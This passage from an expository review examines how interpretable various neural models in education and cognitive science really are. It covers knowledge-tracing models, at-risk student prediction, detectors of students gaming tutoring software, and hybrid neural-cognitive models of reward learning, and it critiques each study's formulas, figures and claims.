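Replacing the layers hardly changes accuracy, and on JunYi it cuts the number of parameters from 219,000 to 68,000. On ASSISTments the simplest design, with a single KAN layer, was also the most accurate. It scored 0.757, against 0.754 for the version with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. This is encouraging, because a simpler design is easier for people to read.

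What the curves contain is less encouraging. After training on JunYi, Yang and colleagues pruned the network and kept connections for only 8 of the 39 skills. They argue that these are hubs on which many other skills depend, and they summarise the result in a formula:

1/y_3 + y_10 + y_11² + y_12 + y_14 + 1/y_16 + y_18² + y_32²

Each y is the gap between the pupil's proficiency and the question's difficulty on one skill, scaled by discrimination. If y_3 grows from 0.2 to 0.4, the term 1/y_3 falls from 5 to 2.5, so greater skill lowers the forecast. The term is undefined when proficiency equals difficulty. Squared terms also fall as a pupil improves if the gap is negative. For example, when y_11 rises from −0.4 to −0.1, its square drops from 0.16 to 0.01. Yang and colleagues suggest that 1/y_3 may reflect a foundational skill whose benefit fades beyond some threshold, but a fading benefit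 would produce a curve that rises and then flattens.

The formula may be only a rough approximation of the fitted curves, since every coefficient is exactly 1. If it is accurate, KAN2CD lacks the monotonicity that made NeuralCD's scores meaningful. The formula is at least short enough for a reader to spot this problem, which would be much harder to find in NeuralCD's hidden layers. The other 31 skills no longer affect the pruned network's forecast, so showing their scores on a dashboard would not help explain it.

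Yang and colleagues conclude from the pruned diagrams and this formula that KAN2CD is as interpretable as the classical models. They measured accuracy, size and training time, but do not report a degree of agreement or a test with teachers. In a survey in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that KAN2CD greatly improves interpretability without reducing predictive accuracy, but four of the survey's five authors also worked on KAN2CD.

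KAN2CD-e, the most accurate version in the table, has the same weakness as Deep-IRT. It first processes separate descriptions of the student, the question and the skills, then combines them in a layer with as many outputs as there are skills. Yang and colleagues propose reading that layer as the student's mastery, but its values also depend on the question, and no expert table specifies which output corresponds to which skill.

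## Training penalties, written rules and constrained weights

Deep-IRT and NeuralCD compute their forecasts from scores that a teacher can read. Developers can also add structure by penalising a network during training, by writing rules that contribute to its forecast, or by restricting its weights enough that a person can read every one. These three methods differ in how much of the network's decision the part an overseer can read accounts for.

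### A penalty that ties a score to an ability estimate

RegKT's side read-out, the proficiency score v, gets its meaning from a penalty. Girard and colleagues first fit a one-parameter IRT model to the training students, which gives each student i a single ability θ_i. They then train the network to reduce this error for each student:

L_i = Σ_t l(ŷ_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + ε · d(v_T, θ_i)

The sum is DKT's usual error, where a_{t+1} is the student's actual next answer, ŷ_{t+1} is the forecast for it, and l grows with the difference between them. In the penalty, v_T is the proficiency score after the student's last answer, and d measures its distance from θ_i, for example as a squared difference. ε sets how much that distance counts, and when it is 0, RegKT is the same as DKT.

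On ASSISTments2009, limited to the 500 most-used questions, RegKT reached an AUC of 0.772, against 0.741 for plain DKT and 0.666 for IRT. On two other real data sets and two simulated ones, it beat DKT by 0.003 to 0.020. Girard and colleagues argue that DKT has enough freedom to fit noise, and that pulling it towards a cruder model restrains it. Their simulations support this, since RegKT's advantage appeared when the simulated students and questions were simple. But they did not compare RegKT with a DKT restrained by an ordinary penalty, such as one on large weights. They also searched for the best settings, and because the search could bring ε close to 0, RegKT could hardly do much worse than DKT. So the gain is real but modest, and it doesn't show that the network makes its forecasts the way IRT does.

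Correcting v does not change RegKT's forecasts, which never use it, but a teacher can still compare v with other evidence about the student. Girard and colleagues make one such comparison in a plot where v approaches a "ground truth" line as a test student answers more questions. They acknowledge in a footnote that the line is only another IRT estimate, calculated on the full data set, so it draws on the same student's answers as v does. The plot is useful for showing that the network has learned to imitate IRT on students it was not trained on, but it is not independent evidence of what the student can do.

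The fixed target also distorts learning curves, which Girard and colleagues suggest drawing from v. Suppose a student gets ten questions wrong, then learns the method and gets ten similar questions right. IRT assumes one unchanging ability, so θ_i corresponds to a success rate of about a half, and the penalty pulls the final score towards that average even though the student has stopped making mistakes. The penalty sets no direct target for the earlier scores.

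A developer could test how much the forecasts depend on v, because both are computed from the hidden state by simple weighted sums. As an invented example, suppose the hidden state has two numbers and v equals the first. If a question's weights on the two numbers are 0.1 and 2, raising v by one unit moves that question's forecast from 0.50 to only 0.52, while raising the second number by one unit moves it to 0.88. Here v would accurately report the first number, but that number would have little effect on the forecast. The test takes little work, and a dashboard that displays v should also show the result.

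### Rules inside the forecast

In *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) put written rules into the calculation of the forecast itself. Their system, Responsible-DKT, uses a programming framework that turns logical rules into parts of a neural network. One rule starts as a sentence that any teacher could dispute: a pupil who answers correctly twice in a row has mastered the material. It becomes part of the network in four steps:

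1. The program records each answer as a set of facts, such as "at step 4 the pupil took quiz 954, which practises skill 3, and got it right".
2. It searches the facts for two right answers in succession on x, where x is a skill or a single quiz. If it finds them, it adds an entry called mastered(x, t) to the network it builds for that pupil.
3. A further rule, correct(t, x) ← mastered(x, t), connects the entry to the forecast through a weight.
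4. Training adjusts that weight along with all the others. A developer can also fix it by hand.

A companion rule adds an entry called not_mastered after three wrong answers. Leaving out some detail, the forecast is then

P(correct) = σ(r + a + w_1 m + w_2 n)

where m and n are the outputs of the two rules and are absent when a rule does not apply. The term r comes from a recurrent network like DKT's. The term a comes from what Hooshyar and colleagues call avg_embed, an average of the network's internal descriptions of the pupil's earlier work on x.

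An overseer can do more here than with RegKT. Suppose r + a is 0.2 and the mastery rule adds 0.8, so the forecast is σ(1.0), or 0.73. A teacher who thinks the two right answers were lucky can have the rule's entry removed, which lowers the forecast to σ(0.2), or 0.55. The effect of this edit is easy to calculate, but the two answers still influence the forecast because they were also used to compute r and a, which nobody can interpret.

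Hooshyar and colleagues count a skill as "mastered" after two right answers. They cite research suggesting that pupils typically need about seven practice opportunities to master a skill, but chose two because many pupils in their data had short histories. They also counted any score outside the lowest quarter of all scores as right, so a pupil can meet the rule by twice scoring above that quarter. If x is a single quiz, as in their worked example, the entry concerns that one exercise and not fractions in general. An advantage of a written rule is that a teacher can argue with all of these choices, but only if the dashboard states them.

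The data came from Opiq, a digital learning platform in Estonia, and covered 167 sixth-grade pupils and 21,471 answers in mathematics. Hooshyar and colleagues held back about 30 pupils for testing. They compared Responsible-DKT with the same network without its rules and with an ordinary DKT. With only a tenth of the training data, the AUCs for pupils' histories of different lengths were:

| Model | First 10 answers | First 50 | First 100 | Full history |
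|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-DKT | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Same network without rules | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary DKT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Responsible-DKT's best AUC was 0.90, using half the training data, compared with 0.80 for ordinary DKT using all of it. This is a large gap for knowledge tracing. The results come from one data set and a small group of test pupils, and have no reported margins of error, but Responsible-DKT did better in every setting.

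Hooshyar and colleagues also measured how often a forecast moved the wrong way, for example by rising after a wrong answer. This inconsistency rate was 0.36 to 0.41 for Responsible-DKT and 0.44 to 0.46 for ordinary DKT. Some of these moves may be sensible, since the next exercise on a skill can be harder than the last. Even so, teachers can't rely on the rules to guarantee sensible updates, because more than a third still go the wrong way. Responsible-DKT's forecasts also changed more between attempts on the same skill, by 0.17 or 0.18 on average, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for DKT.

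A chart of one pupil's work on fractions looks much more orderly: the forecast drops sharply after a mistake and recovers after a right answer. But for that chart, Hooshyar and colleagues set the rule weights by hand and made each rule apply after a single answer. The chart therefore illustrates what rules can do, but gives little evidence of what the trained network does.

### Which rules mattered in Responsible-DKT

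Hooshyar and colleagues' own analysis gives reason to doubt their claim that the accuracy gain came from the teaching rules. For each rule, they report the average size of its output, the average size of its gradient (how much the training error would change if that output changed slightly), and how often it appeared.

| Rule | Output | Gradient | Appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| avg_embed | 1.99 | 0.0008 | 284 |
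| mastered | 1.67 | 0.0004 | 219 |
| not_mastered | 1.86 | 0.0016 | 49 |

The rule avg_embed makes the largest and most frequent contribution. It is listed as a symbolic rule, but it averages learned numbers that have no assigned meaning, so it is about as hard to interpret as a hidden state. The version "without rules" appears to omit avg_embed as well as the two mastery rules. Much of the improvement could therefore come from giving the network a direct summary of the pupil's past work on the same material. That would be sensible engineering, but it would not show that the mastery rules help. Removing one rule at a time would show how much each contributes to the improvement.

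Hooshyar and colleagues conclude from the gradients that repeated errors influence the forecast more than repeated successes. That may be true each time the rule applies, but the totals across all appearances are nearly equal, at about 0.08 for not_mastered and 0.09 for mastered. The gradient also depends on how wrong the forecast was. If a rule feeds the forecast through a weight w, its gradient is w times the gap between forecast and answer, so a rule that applies mostly to pupils whose answers are hard to predict will have a large gradient even when its weight is small.

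All these figures are absolute values, so they omit the signs of the weights, which a teacher would most want to check. The two rules, correct ← mastered and correct ← not_mastered, have the same form, so the second lowers the forecast only if its weight is negative, and the equations don't require that. Maier and colleagues found that such weights in PFA can have the wrong sign when data are scarce. An auditor of Responsible-DKT should ask for the two signed weights before reading any of the explanations.

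For individual pupils, the system shows how much each earlier answer raised or lowered the forecast. It calculates this by multiplying each input by its gradient, which a developer could also do for ordinary DKT. In one example, the pupil's most recent answer had the least influence, which a teacher might find odd in a system meant to track learning. No teacher or pupil tested the explanations, and Hooshyar and colleagues leave the explanations' effect on users' trust to future work.

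### Rules beside the network

EduRiskX keeps its rules and its network apart until the last step. Fu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *EduRiskX*, set out to predict which Open University students were at risk, week by week, from their activity online. They trained a Transformer, a network that can weigh all the earlier weeks against one another, and then froze it. Separately, a program searched the training data for combinations of up to four features that went with being at risk, and this produced 120 rules. Each rule that applies to a student adds between 0.1 and 0.3 to a rule score, which cannot exceed 1. A final formula combines the two risks:

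P_final = σ(α · logit(P_network) + β · logit(P_rules) + b)

The function logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) undoes σ, and training sets only α, β and b at this stage.

EduRiskX's separation of the rules from the network helps an auditor in one respect, because the rule score is a plain sum that anyone can recompute, and deleting a rule doesn't change the network's own estimate. In Responsible-DKT, the network and the rule weights adjust to each other during training, so a rule's weight depends on what the rest of the network has already learned.

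Reading the published rules quickly reveals problems. Fu and colleagues describe rule TW107 as detecting chronic late submission, but its condition is a submission delay of zero or less. Unless they coded delays in reverse, the rule raises the estimated risk for punctual students. It also matches 93 per cent of the records. Rule TW007 is meant to identify students who opened no course content in the first weeks, but it matches every record and so cannot distinguish between students. Rule TEMP001, for declining activity, reportedly matches 91 per cent of students, of whom 85 per cent were at risk. That would put at least 77 per cent of all students at risk, yet the article gives the share as about 12 per cent. Nobody could have found such errors by looking at a Transformer's weights, which is perhaps the best argument for written rules in the study.

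The rules are less closely tied to educational theory than "pedagogically grounded" suggests. A program scored each rule by matching keywords and comparing the wording of the rule's features with descriptions of the theories. The average scores were about 0.16 out of 1, and only 16 of the 120 rules reached 0.3.

EduRiskX's rules are readable, but its explanations are less faithful to how it reaches a score. In one case study, the network put a student's risk at 0.98, the rules gave 0.75, and the combined figure was 0.995. The teacher receives an account of the rules that applied, including a low quiz score and silence on the forum. But EduRiskX treats any score of 0.9 or more as critical, so the network's score was enough on its own, and nobody can read the reasons behind it. The account is plausible and may well be useful for planning help, but it describes evidence that hardly changed the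 result. Its wording is also unreliable, because the article variously describes rule STAT019 as no engagement with content, declining weekly activity, irregular activity and declining access to content.

In another case study, the network rated a student's risk at 0.42, below the usual alarm threshold of 0.5. Three rules added up to 0.45, and Fu and colleagues report that the formula above then gave 0.681. That is exactly the result of a different formula, 0.42 + 0.45 − 0.42 × 0.45, which treats the two risks as independent and which they say they abandoned. Both inputs are below 0.5 and so have negative logits. With α and β at 1 and b at 0, the learned formula would give 0.37 and no alarm. The article does not give the trained values, so a reader cannot tell whether the system would have flagged this student. The learned formula also fails when no rule applies, because logit(0) is minus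 infinity, unless the program replaces the zero.

EduRiskX skips the rules when the network's risk estimate is low. This saves computation, but the rules then can't catch an at-risk student whose estimate is wrongly low. Fu and colleagues call the design a "double safety net", which seems to overstate the protection it gives.

The full system first flagged at-risk students in week 9.3 on average, compared with week 10.6 for its network alone. At week 5 it found 68 per cent of them, against 53 per cent for a standard Transformer. It also flagged more students overall, and, judging by the published scores, about 71 per cent of its week-5 warnings were correct, against 79 per cent for the standard Transformer. By the end of the course, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the standard Transformer or an older recurrent network. Fu and colleagues expect the explanations to win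 teachers' trust, but they report no test with teachers.

### Weights that spell out patterns

Both rule systems leave a large part of the model unreadable. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) tried to make the whole network readable. Their network detects when pupils are "gaming the system", which means exploiting a tutoring program to get through problems without learning, for instance by guessing repeatedly or clicking through hints until the program reveals the answer.

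The data came from 59 students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had labelled short clips of their work, and about 7 per cent showed gaming. Pinto and Paquette used clips of five actions, each described by yes-or-no features such as "asked for help", "wrong answer" or "similar to the previous answer". The network contains up to 2,048 patterns. Each pattern is a grid that covers three consecutive actions, with one weight for each feature of each action, and the network slides it along the clip to detect matches.

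Left alone, training would fill these grids with arbitrary decimals. Pinto and Paquette added four penalties to the training error:

- Each weight should be close to 0 or 1. The penalty is |W² − W|, which is 0 at both of those values and 0.25 halfway between them.
- Each action should have few features set to 1.
- Each action should have at most one type of submission, since a pupil can't ask for help and give a wrong answer in the same action.
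- An action should not combine features of help requests with features of attempted answers, because such a pattern could never match anything.

They also replaced the usual final layer, whose learned weights would have needed their own explanation. The new layer divides the number of matched features by the number the pattern requires, then applies a steep curve that turns anything clearly below 1 into nearly 0. A clip that meets 11 of a pattern's 12 conditions has a ratio of 0.92, so it does not count as a match. The network reports gaming only when a clip fully matches at least one pattern.

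In one of the learned patterns, the student looks for the hint that gives away the answer, then makes a wrong guess, then repeats the previous attempt without reading the error message. A teacher who receives an alert can look up the matching pattern, find the three actions in the log and decide whether they look like gaming. A developer can delete a bad pattern, which removes only the alerts that no other pattern supports. Developers cannot predict the effect of a correction this exactly with RegKT or either of the two rule systems.

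The explanation covers everything the network learned, but it depends on features that people defined beforehand. For example, a log of clicks can't directly show whether a student read an error message, so someone had to decide what counts as reading it. Even a complete match shows only that the student's actions fit the pattern, and a confused student might act the same way as one who is gaming.

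The penalties and the all-or-nothing matching together halted learning, so Pinto and Paquette restarted it 50 times, keeping useful patterns and resetting the rest. They collected 25,981 usable patterns. Removing duplicates left 1,359, and removing those that a more general pattern already covered left 210. Of these, they kept the 132 that worked best together on a separate set of clips.

They measured accuracy mainly by kappa, which is 0 when a detector agrees with the expert's labels no more often than expected by chance and 1 when it agrees perfectly. They compared their detector with others on the same data, including 13 patterns that researchers had written down in 2014 after interviewing an expert.

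| Detector | Kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Early machine-learning model | 0.218 | 0.691 |
| Constrained network | 0.319 | 0.847 |
| 13 expert patterns | 0.330 | not given |
| Statistical model using features based on the expert's reasoning | 0.376 | 0.876 |

The constrained network did about as well as the expert's patterns and clearly better than the early model. None of the detectors is very accurate. When the constrained network flagged gaming, it was right 32 per cent of the time, and it found 42 per cent of the cases. An alert therefore gives a teacher a reason to check the log but does not establish that a student was gaming. The network's kappa fell from 0.541 on the training clips to 0.319 on the test clips, which suggests that some of its patterns fit chance features of the training data, although Pinto and Paquette infer from the test results that it did not overfit.

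The network did not rediscover any of the expert's 13 patterns. Its own patterns averaged 12 conditions, compared with about 5 for the expert's, despite a penalty meant to keep them short. Every weight is readable, but an auditor would have to read 132 long patterns instead of the 13 short ones in the expert's model, which was about as accurate.

For later work, Pinto and Paquette planned to remove the network's constraints one at a time to see what each contributes. They also planned to ask people to predict the network's output from its explanations, and to say what change in a student's actions would reverse it. Pinto (2025), in *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*, ran both tests with people. Education researchers could accurately predict the outputs and identify how to alter them, whether or not they knew much about machine learning.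 This is better evidence than there is for RegKT, Responsible-DKT or EduRiskX, though matching a pattern is a mechanical task, and the participants were researchers rather than teachers.

Pinto also showed the learned patterns to a subject-matter expert, who judged most of them to be valid signs of gaming even though the earlier expert model did not contain them. One expert's opinion can't establish that the patterns are right, and an expert may be inclined to accept a pattern that looks reasonable. But the expert could read the patterns and reject some, and a developer can then remove those from the detector.

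A related approach uses a constrained network only to find rules. *Constrained Multimodal Neural Networks for Interpretable Adaptation Rule Extraction in Game-Based Learning* (2026) describes a network whose weights cannot be negative, so that, as in NeuralCD, raising an input never lowers the result. Its developers extract patterns from the network, check them with a decision tree, and turn them into rules that control an educational game's feedback and its characters' reactions. A teacher can then read the rule that led a character to offer encouragement. The quality of that rule depends on the learner data behind it, and the teacher would have to judge it by watching pupils play.

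## Models of human learning and choice with neural parts

Psychologists also put neural networks inside readable models, often to find out where a theory of human behaviour is wrong. They replace one part of the theory with a network that can learn almost any function, and if the predictions improve, the original part was missing something. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, used this method to study how people learn from rewards. Their models predict people's choices and don't make decisions for anyone, but they are a good test of how much a reader can learn about a network from a diagram of named parts.

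### One update of a reward-learning model

In the experiment, a person repeatedly chose one of four options on a screen and won between 1 and 100 points each time. The payouts drifted, so the person had to keep learning. A standard model of this behaviour, Q-learning, keeps one value Q for each option, which estimates the reward to expect from it. After each choice the model updates the value of the chosen option:

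Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. A second formula turns the four values into the probability of choosing each option a:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(b))

The higher β is, the more consistently the person picks the option with the highest value.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023) fitted this model to 825 people on a similar task in an earlier study, *Predictive and Interpretable*. They obtained α = 0.77 and β = 7.05, with rewards divided by 100 and all values starting at 0.5. Suppose a person picks option A first and wins 80 points. The scaled reward of 0.80 is 0.30 above A's starting value, so A's value rises by 0.77 × 0.30, to 0.731. The model then gives a 63 per cent chance that the person will choose A again, and 12 per cent for each of the others. If A now pays only 30 points, its value falls to 0.399 and the chance of choosing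 it again drops to 14 per cent.

This calculation is easy to follow, and α = 0.77 simply means that people react strongly to the latest reward. But when Eckstein and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate people, its choices lacked typical human patterns.

### Replacing one part at a time

For the 2026 study, Eckstein and colleagues collected 617,871 choices from 862 people, with a different schedule of payouts for each person and each round. They first searched for the best hand-written model and found one with six parameters, which they call Best RL. It adds forgetting, which pulls values back towards a starting level, and a separate score c for the tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice regardless of reward. Choices depend on the sum of Q and c.

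They then replaced the formulas for Q and c with small networks and gradually gave those networks more information. The least constrained model was a plain recurrent network, which mixes all its inputs freely and has no named parts. They tested every model on 86 people whose data they had not used for training.

| Model | What determines the new value of the chosen option | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
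| Best RL | A fixed formula, from the reward and the option's old value | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | A network with the same two inputs | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | A network that also receives the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | A network that receives the reward and its own memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
| Plain recurrent network | No separate value | 68.3% |

The percentages are the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices a person made, although Eckstein and colleagues describe them as the share of choices that the model correctly anticipated. A model that gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to a person's two choices would score 60 per cent, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. Random guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on either measure.

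The step from Best RL to RL-ANN is the most instructive because accuracy barely changed. The network could have learned any rule for combining a reward with an old value, and it learned one very close to the linear formula that psychologists already used. The classical update therefore seems to be about as good as a rule with those two inputs can be, at least on this task. The theory lacked information, since accuracy rose when the network could see the other options' values and rose again when it had its own memory.

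Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people keep rich memories of past rewards and actions, separate from the values that drive their choices, and use those memories to decide what a new reward is worth. This contradicts the common assumption that a few running averages capture everything a person remembers about the task. Memory-ANN supports the conclusion well because it matched the plain recurrent network although it is much more constrained. For example, its reward network receives no information about which option the person chose.

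The simulations also favour Memory-ANN. When people had chosen the same option twice in a row and won 60 points the second time, they were more likely to choose it again if the first win was 40 points than if it was 80, as though they expected the rise to continue. Best RL and RL-ANN do the opposite, because a larger earlier reward raises their running average for that option. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN both reproduced the human pattern. Only Memory-ANN came close to people's habit of repeating one option for long stretches and then trying all four in turn, though it went through all four somewhat less often than people did.

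A model can predict choices well and still fail this kind of simulation. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested models on a task in which the better of two options suddenly becomes the worse one. A simple model based on repetition predicted people's next choices reasonably well, but did not behave like them when it ran on its own. Centaur, a large language model trained on data from many psychology experiments, responded only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all.

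### What stays readable in Memory-ANN

Memory-ANN has four named quantities: the values Q, the repetition scores c, and a memory for each of the two networks. The connections between them are fixed, so rewards cannot affect c, and past actions cannot affect the reward network. The value of an option that the person did not choose can only decay towards its starting level. These constraints hold whatever the networks learn, so a reader can rely on them without inspecting the weights.

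The diagram doesn't show what each network computes. The reward network's memory is smaller than DKT's hidden state but also unlabelled. To interpret it, Eckstein and colleagues fed the network every combination of reward and memory in a realistic range, recorded the output, and looked for the direction in which the memory varied most. That direction controlled how steeply the value rose with the reward, so they interpreted it as sensitivity to reward. As a check, they compared it with people's response times, which the model had never been given, and found that people responded faster when the estimated sensitivity was high. This is good evidence for the interpretation, but it came from a research project on one trained model, and other directions in the memory affected the value in different ways.

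The name "Q-value" has also lost much of its meaning. In Q-learning, Q is an estimate of the average recent reward. Memory-ANN computes each new value without using the old one. It converts the latest reward into a value through an S-shaped curve, and the memory changes the curve. When Eckstein and colleagues gave the network the same reward repeatedly, the value was lower early in the task than later. Readers would therefore be wrong to take Q for an expected reward, even though it is in the same place in the diagram and still drives the choice.

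For the same reason, editing Q has less effect than it appears to. If someone corrects an option's value in Best RL, part of the correction survives the next update. In Memory-ANN, the correction fades while the person being modelled chooses other options, and disappears as soon as they choose the corrected one, because the network then computes a new value from its memory. A corrected ability score in Deep-IRT disappears in much the same way.

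The same trained Memory-ANN is also used for every participant, so its memory might partly infer what sort of person is playing and adjust to that, instead of describing how each person learns. Eckstein and colleagues ran extra analyses and ruled this out as the explanation for their main results, but they accept that it may contribute. A related problem arose in their 2023 study, where a network with the classical inputs learned that low-valued options stayed low whatever reward they gave. They warned that this pattern might come from inattentive people, who would win less and ignore their winnings. So even an easily read curve may describe a mixture of people without fitting any one of them.

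How much a separate memory matters may depend on the task. *Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Reveal Flexible Context-Dependent Information Processing in Reversal Learning* applied the same approach to people choosing between options when the better one switched without warning. Context-ANN outperformed the classical models and reproduced people's behaviour around the switches. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* extended this to other primates, and Context-ANN was the most accurate of several variants. Both studies call the model interpretable. Like Memory-ANN, it is interpretable in the sense that its parts have names and researchers can work out what its networks do by analysing them after training.

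Other researchers try to make the learned function readable. D'Ambrogio (2026) trains a network inside a cognitive model, then turns the network into an equation using symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that gives nearly the same outputs. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the network out of the finished model and has a language model propose changes to a classical one. For a planning task, the language model added a gradual decay of values and a bias against repeating a choice that had just gone unrewarded. A psychologist can dispute either addition. *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* uses networks with only one to four units, which often outperformed classical models on six reward-learning tasks. The units have no meanings assigned in advance, but the networks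 are small enough for researchers to plot everything they do.

### Training a network on a Bayesian model first

In the hybrids above, the theory determines how the parts connect. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, use theory only to prepare the network. They call the method Bayesian distillation with behavioural tuning, and it has two stages:

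1. They write a Bayesian model of how an ideal learner would solve a task, generate a large number of artificial problems and answers from it, and train a network on them until it imitates the model.
2. They continue training the same network on people's real answers, and keep the version that best predicts answers set aside for checking.

One of their four tests is the number game. A hidden program produces some numbers between 1 and 100, and people judge which other numbers it would produce. The Bayesian model considers 5,084 possible rules, such as "even numbers" or "multiples of 6", and assumes the program picks at random from the numbers that fit its rule. Suppose the program has produced 66 and 78. There are 16 multiples of 6 in the range, so that rule would produce this pair with probability (1/16)². There are 50 even numbers, so the "even numbers" rule would produce it with probability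 (1/50)². If both rules were equally likely at the start, "multiples of 6" is now about ten times as likely as "even numbers". The full model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05.

Most people instead miss the multiples of 6 and are drawn to the even numbers. After the second stage, the network's answers for this pair resembled those of a learner who gives "even numbers" a probability of 0.46. Across the test problems, the tuned network's answers had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model.

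Lake and colleagues compared the models by log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to people's actual answers. Values closer to zero are better, and only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Number game | Logical rules | Simple categories | Made-up instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,333 | −79,023 | −5,554 | not calculated |
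| Network after stage 1 only | −31,436 | −77,250 | −5,601 | −466 |
| Network with stage 2 only | −31,465 | −106,926 | −5,925 | −1,654 |
| Network after both stages | −28,158 | −69,424 | −5,261 | −344 |

Both stages clearly help. In the last column, the network learned from only 166 people, which would normally be far too few for its roughly 30 million parameters. A network tuned on one study of simple categories also predicted people in a study run six years later almost as well as a network tuned on that later study.

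After the second stage, though, a reader can no longer rely on the rules from the first stage to understand the network. Lake and colleagues state that tuning is not bound by the original rules, their starting probabilities or even the logic of Bayesian inference. The finished network contains no list of rules to inspect, so they describe it by searching for the mixture of original rules that comes closest to its answers. For the numbers 8, 80 and 48, the mixture gives a weight of 0.26 to "multiples of 8", 0.24 to "ending in 8" and 0.17 to "even numbers". A Bayesian learner would have ruled out "ending in 8" because 80 does not end in 8.

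Such mixtures are useful summaries, and they showed a consistent shift towards simpler rules in the first three tests. But they describe the network's answers, not the steps that produced them, so a plausible mixture may not reflect how the network works. Lake and colleagues also acknowledge that using only the original rules in the mixtures could hide a new rule the network had learned. They confirmed that the search finds the right rules in a network that had only imitated the Bayesian model, but that is the easier case because the right rules are known.

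Lake and colleagues also tuned the Bayesian model on people's answers to the number game. Adjusting only the starting probabilities of the 5,084 rules did not help. When they also let each rule change which numbers it covered, the model achieved about four-fifths of the tuned network's improvement. However, a rule labelled "even numbers" could then give weight to odd ones, so its label would no longer reliably show which numbers it covered.

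### Fitted parameters as measurements of illness

In psychiatry, a model parameter such as a learning rate is meant to measure something about the patient. *The Digital Mind* (Hauser, Skvortsova et al., 2022) argues for models built on mechanisms. Psychiatric diagnoses describe symptoms, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have different underlying problems. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, find it very hard to decide. Clinicians usually assess this by interview, but a model can measure it by fitting a person's choices in a task where they collect as much information as they like before deciding. The fitted model shows how far they depart from the best stopping point. Models can also separate different explanations for similar behavior. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (Schurr, Reznik et al., 2024) cites a study which found that people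 with pathological anxiety avoid risk more than others do but are not more averse to losses.

Hauser and colleagues reported in 2022 that clinicians did not yet use mechanistic models of learning and choice to predict diagnoses or outcomes. Researchers had built these models to reproduce behaviour, so the models' parameters often predicted illness less well than a general machine-learning system trained to predict it. One compromise is to fit the mechanistic model, then use its parameters as inputs to a general predictor. A clinician can at least understand the predictor's inputs if the parameters measure what their names suggest.

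A model's parameters may not be reliable measurements if the model leaves out a mechanism. Eckstein and colleagues warned in 2023 that the other parameters shift to compensate. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes how this could happen in the Horizon Task, an experiment on how people explore unfamiliar options. Any regular pattern that the standard model can't represent may end up in its "decision noise" parameter and look like randomness. Neural networks did find more structure in the same choices. On a scale where 0 means no better than a basic reference model, the standard model scored 0.217 and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. A clinician who saw a high noise value might conclude that a patient chooses erratically when the patient is following a strategy that the model lacks. Probably the best clinical argument for hybrid models is that they can show a mechanism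 is missing before anyone treats the remaining parameters as measurements.

A clinical measurement must also be stable. Schurr and colleagues asked 90 people to complete seven tasks every week for 12 weeks, and estimated 19 parameters for each person each week. They measured stability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in a score that comes from lasting differences between people rather than changes within each person. About half of the parameters had poor to moderate stability, and half had moderate to excellent stability. In one task, where people learned when to press a key and when to hold back, the correlation ranged from 0.45 for the rate of random responses to 0.99 for the weight people gave to rewards and punishments. The tendency to press for rewards and hold back from punishments, even when that was wrong, had a correlation of only 0.48.

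These figures depend heavily on how the parameters are estimated. Schurr and colleagues used a statistical model that grouped the weekly sessions by person and drew each weekly estimate towards that person's average. When they treated every session as if it came from a different person, stability fell for all the parameters and was in the poor range for most. A clinic that sees a patient only once does not have the repeated sessions this method needs.

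Some of the instability was real change rather than a result of short tasks, since the same method gave nearly perfect stability in simulations where the parameters never changed. Practice and mood explained part of the weekly differences. Even the parameter with a stability of 0.99 rose over the weeks with practice, although the differences between people stayed very consistent. A clinician who measured it before and after treatment could mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the treatment.

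The evidence therefore supports using some of these parameters to compare groups in research, but not to make a decision about one patient from a single session. The most stable parameters might be exceptions, though they would still need a correction for practice. Schurr and colleagues mention a large study of self-control in which task scores, including fitted parameters, were much less reliable than questionnaire scores.

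### Giving a system human-like steps

The models so far describe people. Some researchers want to build the same kind of structure into systems that make decisions of their own. Innerebner, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, propose a music recommender based on ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human memory and decision-making. Each song that a listener has played gets an activation, which stands for how easily it would come to mind. Leaving aside associations with what the listener is doing now, the formula is

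B = ln(Σ_j t_j^(−d))

where t_j is the time since the j-th play and d sets the speed of forgetting. Take d = 0.5 and measure time in days. A song played one day ago and four days ago has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5), or 0.41. A song played only once, a day ago, has ln(1), or 0.

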